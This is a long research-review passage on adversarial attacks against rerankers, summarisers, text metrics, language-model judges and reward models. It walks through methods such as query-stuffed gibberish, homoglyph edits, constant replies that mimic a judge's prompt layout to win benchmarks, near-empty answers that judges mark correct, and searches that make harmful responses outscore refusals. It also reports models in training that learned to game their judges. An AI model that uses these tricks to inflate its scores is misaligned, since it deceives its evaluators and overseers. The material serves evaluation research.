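A meaningless passage can rank first without any search for effective wording. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, made passages by drawing words at random from a large collection and put the query at the beginning three times. Four rerankers, each ordering 100 candidates, ranked these passages first between 20% and 39% of the time. With three of the four, random words worked better than a real passage on another subject with the same query added. MonoT5-large, for example, ranked the random words first 39.0% of the time and the real passage 27.2%. Tamber and Lin suggest that the query stands out more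 when the text around it is incoherent.

The repeated query makes this attack different from a semantic collision, because the passage mentions the subject, though it gives no information about it. Any reader would reject the passage at a glance, but the attacker doesn't need the model's weights or scores to write it.

Tamber and Lin also asked GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, to grade passages from 0 to 3. It never gave the top grade to a scrambled passage that began with the query, however many times they repeated the query. But when they put a random sentence at the start of a relevant passage, it gave the top grade 53.2% of the time. Part of that grade is deserved, since most of the passage still answers the question. A model that rejects scrambled text evidently won't always mark down a good passage with a stray sentence in it.

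Attacks can still work when the attacker sees even less. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write one sentence that lifts a document in the rankings, using only the order of the results and not the ranking model's weights or scores. Adding the sentence moved 44.5% of documents ranked between 51st and 100th into the top ten, along with 22.2% of documents in the last five places out of 1,000.

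Bigdeli and colleagues say that the trained writer no longer needs access to the ranker. But their procedure tries several sentences at several places in the document and keeps the version that ranks highest, so an attacker would still have to see the rankings.

The inserted sentences are fluent and must include at least five terms connected with the query, which may be why they also work on a ranker they weren't trained against. The researchers trained their sentence generator against one ranker, and its sentences were about as successful against another based on RoBERTa, moving 43.1% and 23.5% of the two groups of documents into the top ten. Song and colleagues' collisions had failed completely when moved to RoBERTa. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and the later procedure can choose the best sentence for each ranker. But many rankers will probably give a high score to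 a sentence full of relevant terms, whereas a string of odd words may work only because of how one particular ranker behaves.

### Rankers built on large language models

Bigdeli and colleagues also tried the same attack on RankZephyr, a reranker built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. RankZephyr orders a batch of documents together instead of scoring each one separately. The attack was much weaker here. It moved 19.0% of the documents from places 51 to 100 into the top ten, and 5.6% of those from the bottom.

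An older method in the comparison, Brittle-BERT, produces text closer to gibberish by placing a short run of trigger words at the start of the document. It got 12.9% and 4.2% of the two groups into the original ranker's top ten, but only 0.6% and 0.1% into RankZephyr's. The lower rates are encouraging, but they don't show that RankZephyr resists gibberish in general, because nobody in this comparison searched for trigger words against RankZephyr itself. The 2020 results show that an attack's success depends heavily on targeting the right model.

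*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) optimises text word by word against such rerankers and adds it to product descriptions. The method balances the effect on the ranking against readability, and sometimes the text it produces is readable but has no effect. In one case, it added a fluent passage about film and television work to a camera listing, and the reranker's decision didn't change. Song and colleagues' natural method had the same problem, particularly with the summariser. When a search for readable text fails, that is only weak evidence that unreadable text would fail too.

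Other recent attacks keep most of a readable text and damage small parts of it. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) attacks systems in which a language model answers from documents it is given by a search step. On one set of questions, the last step of the attack changed about five characters per text, or 1.3% of the text, to influence the reranker's score. *SentAttack* (2026) joins a document to others that move it closer to the query, then swaps in synonyms. These attacks can produce nonsense as a by-product. In one *SentAttack* example, "What does GRIP stand for?" became "what does grasping stand for?"

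### Summarisers that write their own sentences

A chatbot asked for a summary writes new sentences instead of copying them from the source, as PreSumm does. It doesn't give the user a list of scored sentences, so a tester can't check whether gibberish ranked first. The tester can still check whether the summary includes the inserted text or omits an important sentence.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, exploited lead bias, the tendency of summarisation models to favour opening sentences. They gave several models sets of news stories to summarise together, then altered or moved the opening sentences of the first story. An attacker might do this to keep a false claim out of the summaries that a fact-checker reads. The attack needs no access to the models' weights or scores. The table gives the share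 of summaries that still included the lead sentence.

| Change | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Extra characters in important words | 91.4% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| Sentence paraphrased | 83.5% | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Important word respelled with look-alike characters | 36.6% | 64.7% | 32.9% |
| Sentence moved to the end of its story | 28.7% | 34.6% | 16.4% |
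| First story moved to last place | 21.7% | 19.0% | 11.9% |

Typing errors hardly affected the chatbots but had a large effect on BART, an older summariser, where extra characters cut the share from 87.4% to 18.8%. Reordering the text without changing any words worked on all of them.

Some of that behaviour is reasonable. Journalists put the most important facts first, so a sentence at the end of a story usually matters less, and a good human summariser might drop it too. The effect of look-alike characters is harder to excuse, since the text looks the same to a reader. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) gives an example in which one letter of "silicon" was replaced with a similar Cyrillic letter. The summary then left out the opening sentence, which contained the article's main technical result.

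The chatbots in the table are several generations old, and lead bias may be weaker in newer models. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how closely summaries matched each part of their source. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Only 4% to 8% of summaries clearly favoured the beginning over the middle. The differences are small, but the study measured ordinary texts and whole sections, so it could easily miss the loss of one sentence, which is what Thota and Nilizadeh looked for.

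Moving a sentence to the end may not be the strongest version of the attack. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier work on question answering in which models used information best at the beginning or end of a long input and worst in the middle. A tester should also try moving the sentence to the middle.

Researchers have paid less attention to inserted text. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) tested a system that picks search results, summarises them and cites its sources. In one attack, the researchers put irrelevant or harmful text into a result's snippet, the short extract that the system reads, and had a trained language model rewrite the snippet to make it more likely to be cited. The attack failed only because the rewriting model left the added text out, so the overview never received it. In another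 attack, the overview did cite a result with a generated snippet, but the researchers had used the same overview to supply the reward when they trained their rewriting model. Neither attack shows what a current summariser does with a sentence of pure gibberish in the middle of an article. Testing that would require only the article, the inserted sentence and someone to read the summary.

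## Testing metrics and model judges that score whole summaries and replies

Researchers also score finished summaries and replies to measure how good a system is. For summaries, they have long used automatic metrics, which compare the system's text with one that a person wrote. More recently, they have used model judges, general language models prompted to grade or compare texts. Scoring usually happens after the system has produced its output, so fooling a metric or judge may change the results in a research paper without changing what users read. But if developers use a judge to choose between replies or to reward a model in training, a fooled score can affect the output.

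### How ROUGE and BERTScore compare texts

ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. The version that Mu and Lim attacked in 2022 works out ROUGE-1 as

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in summary + words in reference)

Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new bridge" and a system writes "the council rejected the bridge". Both texts contain "council", "bridge" and two uses of "the", so the ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 6) = 0.73, although the summary reverses the decision. The scrambled text "bridge the new council the" shares five words with the reference and scores 0.91, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. METEOR, a related metric, also accepts synonyms and different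 forms of a word as matches.

BERTScore pairs each token in one text with the token in the other whose vector is most similar, then averages the similarities. A summary can therefore get credit for writing "car" where the reference has "vehicle".

### A dot that outscores every summariser

With its default settings, BERTScore gives a single full stop an average score of about 0.892 when compared with ordinary sentences. SimCLS, a 2021 system and the best of the six real summarisers in Mu and Lim's main comparison, averaged 0.8885 on news articles.

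Mu and Lim call the dot an imitator of all strings but don't explain how it works. One likely reason it scores well is that default scores are bunched near the top of the scale. All six summarisers score between 0.864 and 0.889, so even a poor match starts high. The dot is also easy to match, since nearly every reference contains a full stop, and a one-token text has no wrong words to lower its average.

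The dot scores zero on ROUGE, so Mu and Lim built a longer string in two parts to fool several metrics at once. For the first part, they used the genetic search described earlier to find a run of symbols that scored well on BERTScore against one reference summary. They then continued the search on the summary that the string matched worst, and repeated this step. After fewer than ten summaries, the string scored well against almost any other summary.

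The second part is different for each article. A neural network predicts which of the article's words will appear in the reference, and a program copies the longest stretches made up of those words. This works because about three-quarters of the words in the references also appear in the articles. The result starts readable but soon breaks into fragments such as "three in the. the Ashes and he s".

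| Output, with scores multiplied by 100 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Symbols and broken sentences | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| The same, copying shorter stretches too | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

The symbols and the broken sentences in the string don't interfere with each other. ROUGE ignores the symbols. BERTScore's model reads only the first 512 tokens, so if the symbols take up more than that, the broken sentences don't affect its score. The string scores lower than SimCLS on ROUGE-2, which depends more on word order.

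The broken sentences are badly written, but they relate to the article and contain many of the right words, so some of their ROUGE score is deserved. The dot and the symbols are gibberish, and they fooled only BERTScore.

This is a problem for studies that use BERTScore as evidence about meaning. Mu and Lim point out that researchers often use it to check that an adversarial edit has kept a text's meaning, and a flawed metric can make that check worthless. Song and colleagues used it for the opposite purpose, to check that their collisions were unrelated to the input. Their below-zero averages suggest that they used the rescaled version of BERTScore. Rescaling usually subtracts one constant and divides by another, so the dot would still score higher than SimCLS. A metric that rates a dot as highly as a good summary is unreliable for judging whether strange text is related to the input, so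 a low score doesn't prove that a collision is unrelated.

Users are unlikely to see any of these strings. But a fooled metric changes a system's place in a table of results, and this can influence which system other researchers build on. Mu and Lim cite a survey in which more than 90% of neural text generation studies relied mainly on automatic scores, and about half relied only on them. The effect is more direct when developers train a summariser to raise its metric scores, as some have done with ROUGE.

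A reader could object that anyone who looked at this output would reject it. Mu and Lim agree that the strings are easy to detect, and they suggest checking for grammar or runs of symbols. They reply that the scoring systems are so weak that even the crudest attack works. If a metric required grammatical sentences, they argue, an attacker could search for fluent sentences that are false. This reply is convincing for a metric that researchers run on 11,490 test articles without reading the summaries. But the fluent attack is only a prediction, and its output would no longer be gibberish.

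### Short phrases that raise a judge's grade

A model judge can grade a summary or reply without a reference text. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for short phrases that would raise the grade of any text they were added to. They used SummEval, which has 100 news passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, and TopicalChat, which has 60 conversations with six machine-written replies each.

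Their search added each word in an English word list to the end of just 40 summaries or 24 replies and kept the word that raised the average score most. It then chose a second word the same way, and so on up to four words. The researchers tested the resulting phrases on held-out passages and conversations.

The judge was FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters. In one set of tests, it graded each text from 1 to 5. In the other, it compared two texts at a time, in both orders, to cancel out any preference based on position. The table shows the effect of adding four words.

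| Quality judged | Average grade | Grade with phrase | Average win rate | Win rate with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: overall | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Summary: consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Reply: overall | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50.0% | 53.9% |
| Reply: continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 50.0% | 54.1% |

When the judge gave grades, the phrase moved nearly every text to first place among the candidates for its passage or conversation. So a system that showed the highest-graded of 16 summaries would usually have shown the one with the phrase, even if it was the worst. Raina and colleagues calculated these ranks but didn't build such a system. They also attached the phrase to a real summary or reply each time, so they didn't test whether gibberish alone could rank first.

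The judge was much harder to fool when it compared texts than when it graded them. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase only has to exploit a weakness in the judge to raise a grade, but has to work against whatever text appears beside it to win comparisons. Another possible explanation is that FlanT5-xl was better at comparing than at grading. Its rankings of overall summary quality had a correlation of 0.55 with people's when it compared texts and 0.25 when it graded them. For the continuity of replies, however, the two correlations were almost equal at about 0.43, and the phrase still had far more effect on the grades. Comparing also takes more computation, since comparing 16 summaries with each other in both orders takes 240 runs of the judge, while grading them takes 16.

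Raina and colleagues then tried the grading phrases on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The phrases for continuity worked well on nearly all of them. Those for the overall quality of replies worked less well, and the results for summaries were mixed. GPT-3.5 was easier to fool with shorter phrases, perhaps because the later words exploited quirks of FlanT5-xl.

### Constant replies that win benchmarks

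*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", programs that give the same reply to every prompt, on three benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each reply with one from a reference model, and MT-Bench scores each reply from 1 to 10.

A constant reply succeeded when it copied the layout of the judge's own prompt. The judge receives its instructions and both replies as one long text, and it treated part of the constant reply as a new comparison to decide. Replies that praised their own accuracy or asked the judge to pick them won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. An optimised string of tokens also failed against GPT-4 when Zheng and colleagues used it alone.

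This reply won 76.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length. Zheng and colleagues then used random search to find a string of mostly meaningless tokens, and adding it before the reply raised the figure to 86.5%. The best verified real model won 57.5%, and the best community entry won 78.5%. The constant reply also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, against 82.6 for the best real model, and 9.55 on MT-Bench, against 8.96. The researchers didn't use the benchmarks' questions in the search, so they had not fitted the string to the test.

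Two of these benchmarks have the judge compare texts, a method that had held up fairly well against Raina and colleagues' phrases. Those phrases had to make one text seem better than another. The constant reply instead caused the judge to misidentify the texts it was comparing, and using comparisons does not prevent that.

With judges from the Llama 3 family, the meaningless tokens mattered much more. The copied layout alone won only 2.9% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.4% with the 70-billion-parameter one. Adding an optimised string raised these to 95.4% and 95.1%. The search ran for 8,192 steps, compared with 384 for GPT-4 on the same benchmark, so the figures don't show which judge is easier to fool with equal effort.

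Here the fooled score changes a model's place on a leaderboard. Anyone who tried the null model would see at once that it was useless, so a dishonest developer would do better to add the trick to a real model's replies. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, and its win rate with the Llama judges rose above 90%.

### Near-empty answers marked correct

Some judges have an easier task because they get the correct answer along with the question and only have to decide whether a response matches it. They can still accept a response that contains no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions in mathematics and other subjects. Some were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the others were stock openings that announce a solution without giving one.

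| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

An average across question sets can hide a serious weakness on one of them. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted less than 1% of near-empty responses on a general question set, but accepted a blank space as a response to 57.7% of the problems in a mathematics set.

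A larger judge can be easier to fool than a smaller one. Qwen2.5 72B was fooled about five times as often as the 7B version. Having the judge reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the 72B model's rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

In a benchmark, these mistakes would inflate a model's accuracy. In training, they change what the model writes by rewarding it for useless responses. Zhao and colleagues found the problem when a model's responses shrank during a training run to stock openings of fewer than 30 tokens, which the Qwen2.5 72B judge kept marking as correct. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a related case in which an agent in training learned to fill its actions with strings of increasingly complex code, and the judge wrongly passed them.

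### Retests on newer judges

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for more strings that judges would accept in place of an answer. They took candidates from the words to which each judge assigned a high probability of coming next at that point in the prompt. Unlike most strings from a gradient search, the results are text that a model in training might plausibly write.

The strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. That figure overstates the judges' weakness, because it counts a question if any string succeeds from a pool that could hold several hundred or more. The median success rate for a single string was 30.3%. In these tests, the strings also replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues instead added them to a written-out wrong solution, the average success rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a model trained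 to mark mathematics, 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and no more than 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) found large differences between judges released in the same year. It tested them with 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one symbol on 84.7% of the problems, a stock opening on 3.2%, and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted the stock opening on 1.5%, a one-word verdict on 0.4%, and none of the others. Random characters almost never fooled either judge, so a test that used only random characters would have missed the symbol that fooled Qwen3.6-35B.

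The type of judge may matter more than its age. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that simple patterns fool generative judges, which write out a verdict, in up to 77.9% of cases. Discriminative verifiers, which classify an answer as right or wrong, resist such patterns well. One of these, xVerify, accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems.

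Lyu and colleagues tested only fixed strings, so Qwen3.8-27B's good result doesn't show that it would withstand strings found by a search. *FlipJev* (2026) did use a search, against a model that makes yes-or-no decisions. One optimised ending per dataset reversed the decision for 43% of new documents, while a neutral note reversed none. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on ten judges and found no family of models that resisted consistently.

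A string that a judge nearly always accepts may still have no effect on training. When Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on verdicts from several judges, the first string it learned to use was often not the one the judge accepted most. How often the model already wrote each string also mattered. Without extra examples to make the strings more common, the model learned none of them in 300 steps.

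## Testing a reward model

Researchers have searched for flaws in reward models using methods of very different strength. The weakest only scores single tokens, while the strongest trains a language model to produce high-scoring gibberish.

### Every possible one-token reply

Christian and colleagues tested every one-token reply on ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which a single token can answer well. Nine of the models were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

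Most of the top results are sensible. Eight of the ten models ranked some spelling of "love" first, and the other two ranked "LIFE" and "freedom" first. But GRM-Llama3-8B ranked the special token that marks the end of a text second and the code fragment ".Nullable" sixth, ahead of "happiness". Two more code fragments, ".fromLTRB" and "InterruptedException", were also in its top 20.

A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer scores code very differently. Code fragments fill most of the bottom of its ranking, with ".assertFalse" last at −11.43, compared with 3.36 for "freedom". Someone who tested only this model might conclude that reward models give stray code low scores.

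The models' scoring scales differ as much as their rankings. The average token scored −30.4 with one 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork, −9.3 with the next version of that model, and 16.6 with an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer. A raw score of 0 would be far above average for the first model and far below average for the last.

To measure how much the models disagree, Christian and colleagues also used them to score about 7,500 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. They compared the models' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The average τ between two models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order on average, where chance would give 50%. Five models ranked "Unconditional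 love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Because the models disagree this much about ordinary phrases, a string that fools one reward model may well not fool another.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This is partly because positive words are more common, but after the researchers controlled for that, the effect was still statistically significant in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever. How often a word appears in English has little to do with whether it answers the question. The researchers suspect that the preference comes from the language model on which each reward model was built.

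An exhaustive search is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring single token for this prompt. It takes at most about 256,000 runs of the model, roughly as many as a full Greedy Coordinate Gradient search uses on one string. But most prompts need a reply longer than one token, and the test provides very little information about those.

### Two tokens and more

For longer replies, Christian and colleagues switched to Greedy Coordinate Gradient and searched on the smallest of their models, which has 2 billion parameters. That model's highest-scoring single token was "LOVE", at 4.56. The search found "** LOVE **", at 9.05, and "** LIFE.", at 9.45. Pairs of asterisks mark bold type in chat replies, so adding this formatting to "LOVE" raised its score by about 4.5 points. The model's single-token scores range from −9.6 to 4.6.

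The researchers then stopped asking for one word and searched for longer answers. For the best thing ever, a search starting from a row of x's found a string that scored 9.68. It begins "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**" and trails off into fragments. For the worst thing ever, one string scored 7.52. It begins with a claim of expertise, "PHD HERE Never measurable", and ends with a boast, "This famous response WINS!" Neither string reads like careful writing, but both contain bits of an answer.

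The search for high scores ended in broken but relevant English. When the researchers searched for the lowest scores instead, they got strings of code fragments that scored around −17, so this model heavily penalises at least one kind of gibberish.

These searches don't establish score success in the sense used here, because Christian and colleagues didn't score a well-written answer to the same question for comparison. They also had limited computing power and ran the longer searches on only one model. The results do show that the highest-scoring replies can be ungrammatical.

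### Editing a rejected response until it wins

Tamber and colleagues measured score success directly on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each of its prompts comes with one chosen response and three rejected ones. They removed every prompt on which any tested model already scored a rejected response above the chosen one, then drew 100 prompts from the rest. The goal was to edit each of the 300 rejected responses until it outscored the chosen one.

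The filter ensures that every success comes from the edits, not from a mistake the model was already making. It also removes the prompts that were hardest for the models, so the score gap between chosen and rejected responses is probably wider than usual on the remaining prompts. The same attack might therefore need fewer edits on an unfiltered set.

The search had the same budget as their attack on search rankers, about 131,000 scored texts per response. After each step it kept the best 16 texts, up to half of them from the previous step, and made 16 variants of each. The variants again came from simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, or swaps suggested by a language model that fills in blanks.

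The table gives the share of rejected responses that ended up ahead, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues trained the first model without any defence against such attacks. The other three are from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of leading open reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs.

| Reward model | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fill-in-the-blank swaps |
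|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues' own, 3B | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

The fill-in-the-blank swaps were the most successful against every model, although they don't use the gradient. They are also the weakest evidence about whether gibberish can fool a model, because their output stays fairly readable and some swaps may improve the response. Tamber and colleagues caution that when a single swap of this kind raises the score, the new word may simply suit the context. The simple edits, such as scrambling characters and repeating words, are stronger evidence because they rarely make an answer better.

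In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a guide to building a program that generates racial slurs. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected one gives eight steps. The researchers left the first five steps unchanged and edited the rest. After 371 gradient-guided swaps, the edited response outscored the refusal, although its later steps had become gibberish such as "Reflos the following infer razell generator". Simple edits also raised its score above the refusal's, but took 4,295 changes, over eight times the limit in the main test.

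The winner in this example is half harmful advice and half gibberish. It shouldn't outscore a refusal, but the readable half may account for part of its score. Tamber and colleagues don't report how much of the original text usually survives, so their rates measure how often corrupting a bad response can make it outscore a good one, not how often pure gibberish would win.

### Size, training data and search effort

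The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model was harder to fool than both the smaller and the larger version. It also did much better than Tamber and colleagues' own model, which was trained from the same Llama 3.2 model on far fewer preference pairs. The extra data may have helped, although the training probably differed in other ways. Even so, more than half of the simple-edit attacks on the Skywork model succeeded.

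Size seemed to help more in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which tests process reward models, which score the steps of a worked solution rather than the whole response. The researchers optimised up to 100 tokens to add to attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their search adjusts a blend of tokens at each position, as Song and colleagues' aggressive method does, and pushes each blend towards a single token.

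With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, 100 adversarial tokens raised the average reward from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens also worked on a later year's problems, raising the reward from 0.305 to 0.924. Rewards stayed low with random tokens. But with the 7-billion-parameter version, the best result was a rise from 0.287 to 0.352. The researchers attribute the larger model's resistance to its more distributed internal representations, but they compared only two sizes, and the results for Skywork-Reward-V2 don't show resistance increasing with size.

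In the same study, a Qwen process reward model's score started at 0.658 and fell to 0.437 with 100 optimised tokens, although the search was meant to raise it. The same method had succeeded against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so this is some evidence that the Qwen model is harder to attack. But the search may also have suited one model and not the other.

Tamber and colleagues measured how an attack's success depends on the number of texts tried, though they tested a search retriever, not a reward model. With 64 variants per step and 128 steps, simple edits put an irrelevant passage first 72.2% of the time. With 256 variants and 512 steps, or 16 times as many scored texts, the rate was 99.7%. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have reported that the attack failed more than a quarter of the time, although it almost never failed at the larger one.

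The same researchers also inserted unrelated sentences into the chosen responses. They placed 100 random sentences at the start, middle or end, and had a language model work another 100 into the text. Only 2.33% of the insertions raised the score from their own reward model, compared with 21.1% for their reranker and 31.2% for their retriever.

This rate isn't comparable with the rates for edited responses. The chosen response was already ahead of its rivals, so the score increase that counted as a success here could not change which response won. However, the test also didn't search for the most effective sentence. If each sentence had an independent 2.33% chance of success, an attacker who could try 100 and keep the best would succeed about 90% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some responses' scores are likely to be much easier to inflate than others.

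### Training a model to exploit disagreement

A search that edits responses has to start again for each one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, which instead trains a language model to write responses that one reward model overrates. No person checks the responses during training, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model to tell overrated responses from good ones. If the first model gives a response a high score and the second gives it a very low one, the first is probably wrong.

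For a prompt x and a response y, the attacking model receives the reward

R_adv(x, y) = R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R_adv(x, y) = R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T(x) is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. The constant C is a penalty for falling short of the threshold. (The paper's appendix sets it at −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the formula needs +25.)

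Suppose that λ is 10, T is 0 and C is 25, and the attacking model writes three responses with these invented scores.

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | 1.2 | 1.0 | −8.8 |
| An answer with nonsense in the middle | 0.5 | −3.0 | 30.5 |
| Nonsense throughout | −0.2 | −4.0 | −25.2 |

The good answer has the highest target score but gets little reward, because both reward models rate it well. The response with nonsense in the middle gets the most reward, although the target rates it only slightly above average. Once a response passes the threshold, lowering the second model's score by a point adds ten times as much reward as raising the target's score by a point. Adv-RM therefore searches for bad responses that the target rates above average, rather than for the highest possible target score.

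Bukharin and colleagues used a simulation to check which parts of the method matter, with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. They trained two smaller reward models on the same data in different orders and attacked one of them. An attack met their strict standard if the attacked model scored the response above average while the stand-in scored it near the bottom of the range for ordinary responses. The full method met this standard 92.9% of the time. Without the final step, which discards weak attacks, the rate fell to 73.3%. Giving the two reward models equal weight reduced it to 16.4%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero.

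The fact that the method works at all in this simulation supports the earlier point about what preference data leave undetermined. The two reward models were trained on the same comparisons, yet they disagreed sharply on many responses. On ordinary responses, the size of the disagreement had almost no relation to quality (correlation −0.05). On the attacking model's responses, the correlation was −0.70, so a large disagreement was a fairly good sign of a bad response.

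### Three leading models, three weaknesses

Bukharin and colleagues, most of whom worked at NVIDIA, then attacked three leading open reward models, one from Skywork and two from NVIDIA's own Nemotron family. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial response to an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them, and they could call a pair equal. Two general language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B, judged responses to 128 prompts. A language model's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the responses.

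The last column is a baseline. For it, the researchers trained a policy in the usual way to raise the target's score, but for three times as many steps as gave the best results.

| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 3 405B | Over-optimised policy, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
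| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

With about 50 pairs per method, these percentages are rough. A result of 50 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 94%, and the other two human figures have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. The gap between Adv-RM and the baseline is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

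The 24% success rate from Llama 3 405B is harder to explain, since people put the same attack at 83%. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial responses may fool the judge as well as the target, which would make the attack look weaker than it is. This seems plausible, particularly because the target in that row was also built on a Llama model and might share some of the judge's weaknesses. The judge also had to give the same answer in both orders, which would lower the rate further. A tester who relied on this judge alone would have badly underestimated how often the attack succeeds.

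The over-optimised policy did poorly as an attack because its responses were often good. The researchers describe the responses from the simulation, which tended to have only minor quirks such as too much formatting. Training too long against a reward model is therefore a weak way to look for its worst errors, at least over the 240 steps in this test.

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each model. The Skywork model could give high scores to responses that merely repeat the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long response, and the 340-billion-parameter one gave unexpectedly high scores to text without punctuation. Because only one of these weaknesses involves gibberish, the success rates cover bad responses in general.

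The attacks transferred only weakly between models in the case of the Skywork model, and not at all between the two Nemotrons. Li and colleagues found stronger transfer within one model family, even to a larger model that gives a different kind of verdict. They took tokens that had fooled a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, which answers yes or no, and inserted them into rejected responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama-based model that scores responses from 1 to 5 then gave 80.9% of them a 4 or 5.

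Adv-RM takes about as much computing time as training a chat model on preferences, roughly 190 hours on A100 graphics cards for one attacking model with 8 billion parameters. It looks for responses that the target scores much higher than a second model does, so it misses those that both models overrate. Gibberish that fools reward models in general would therefore be hard to find this way.

### Searching beyond readable text

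Another limitation of an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning is that it starts out writing normal sentences and can learn only from the scores of texts it produces. If it never writes "null null seven", it will never discover that this text scores well. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* gets around this with the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), which scrambles the attacking model's tokens before the reward model scores them.

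Every token in a vocabulary has a number, and a mapping replaces each number with another. In an invented example, the mapping turns "the dog ran home" into "copper Tuesday null seven". The attacking model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a program converts each one with the mapping and sends the result to the reward model along with the original prompt.

| What the attacking model writes | What the reward model scores | Score | Advantage |
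|---|---|---|---|
| the dog ran home | copper Tuesday null seven | −5 | −1.00 |
| the dog ran | copper Tuesday null | −3 | −0.33 |
| dog ran home | Tuesday null seven | −3 | −0.33 |
| ran ran home | null null seven | 3 | 1.67 |

The advantage compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

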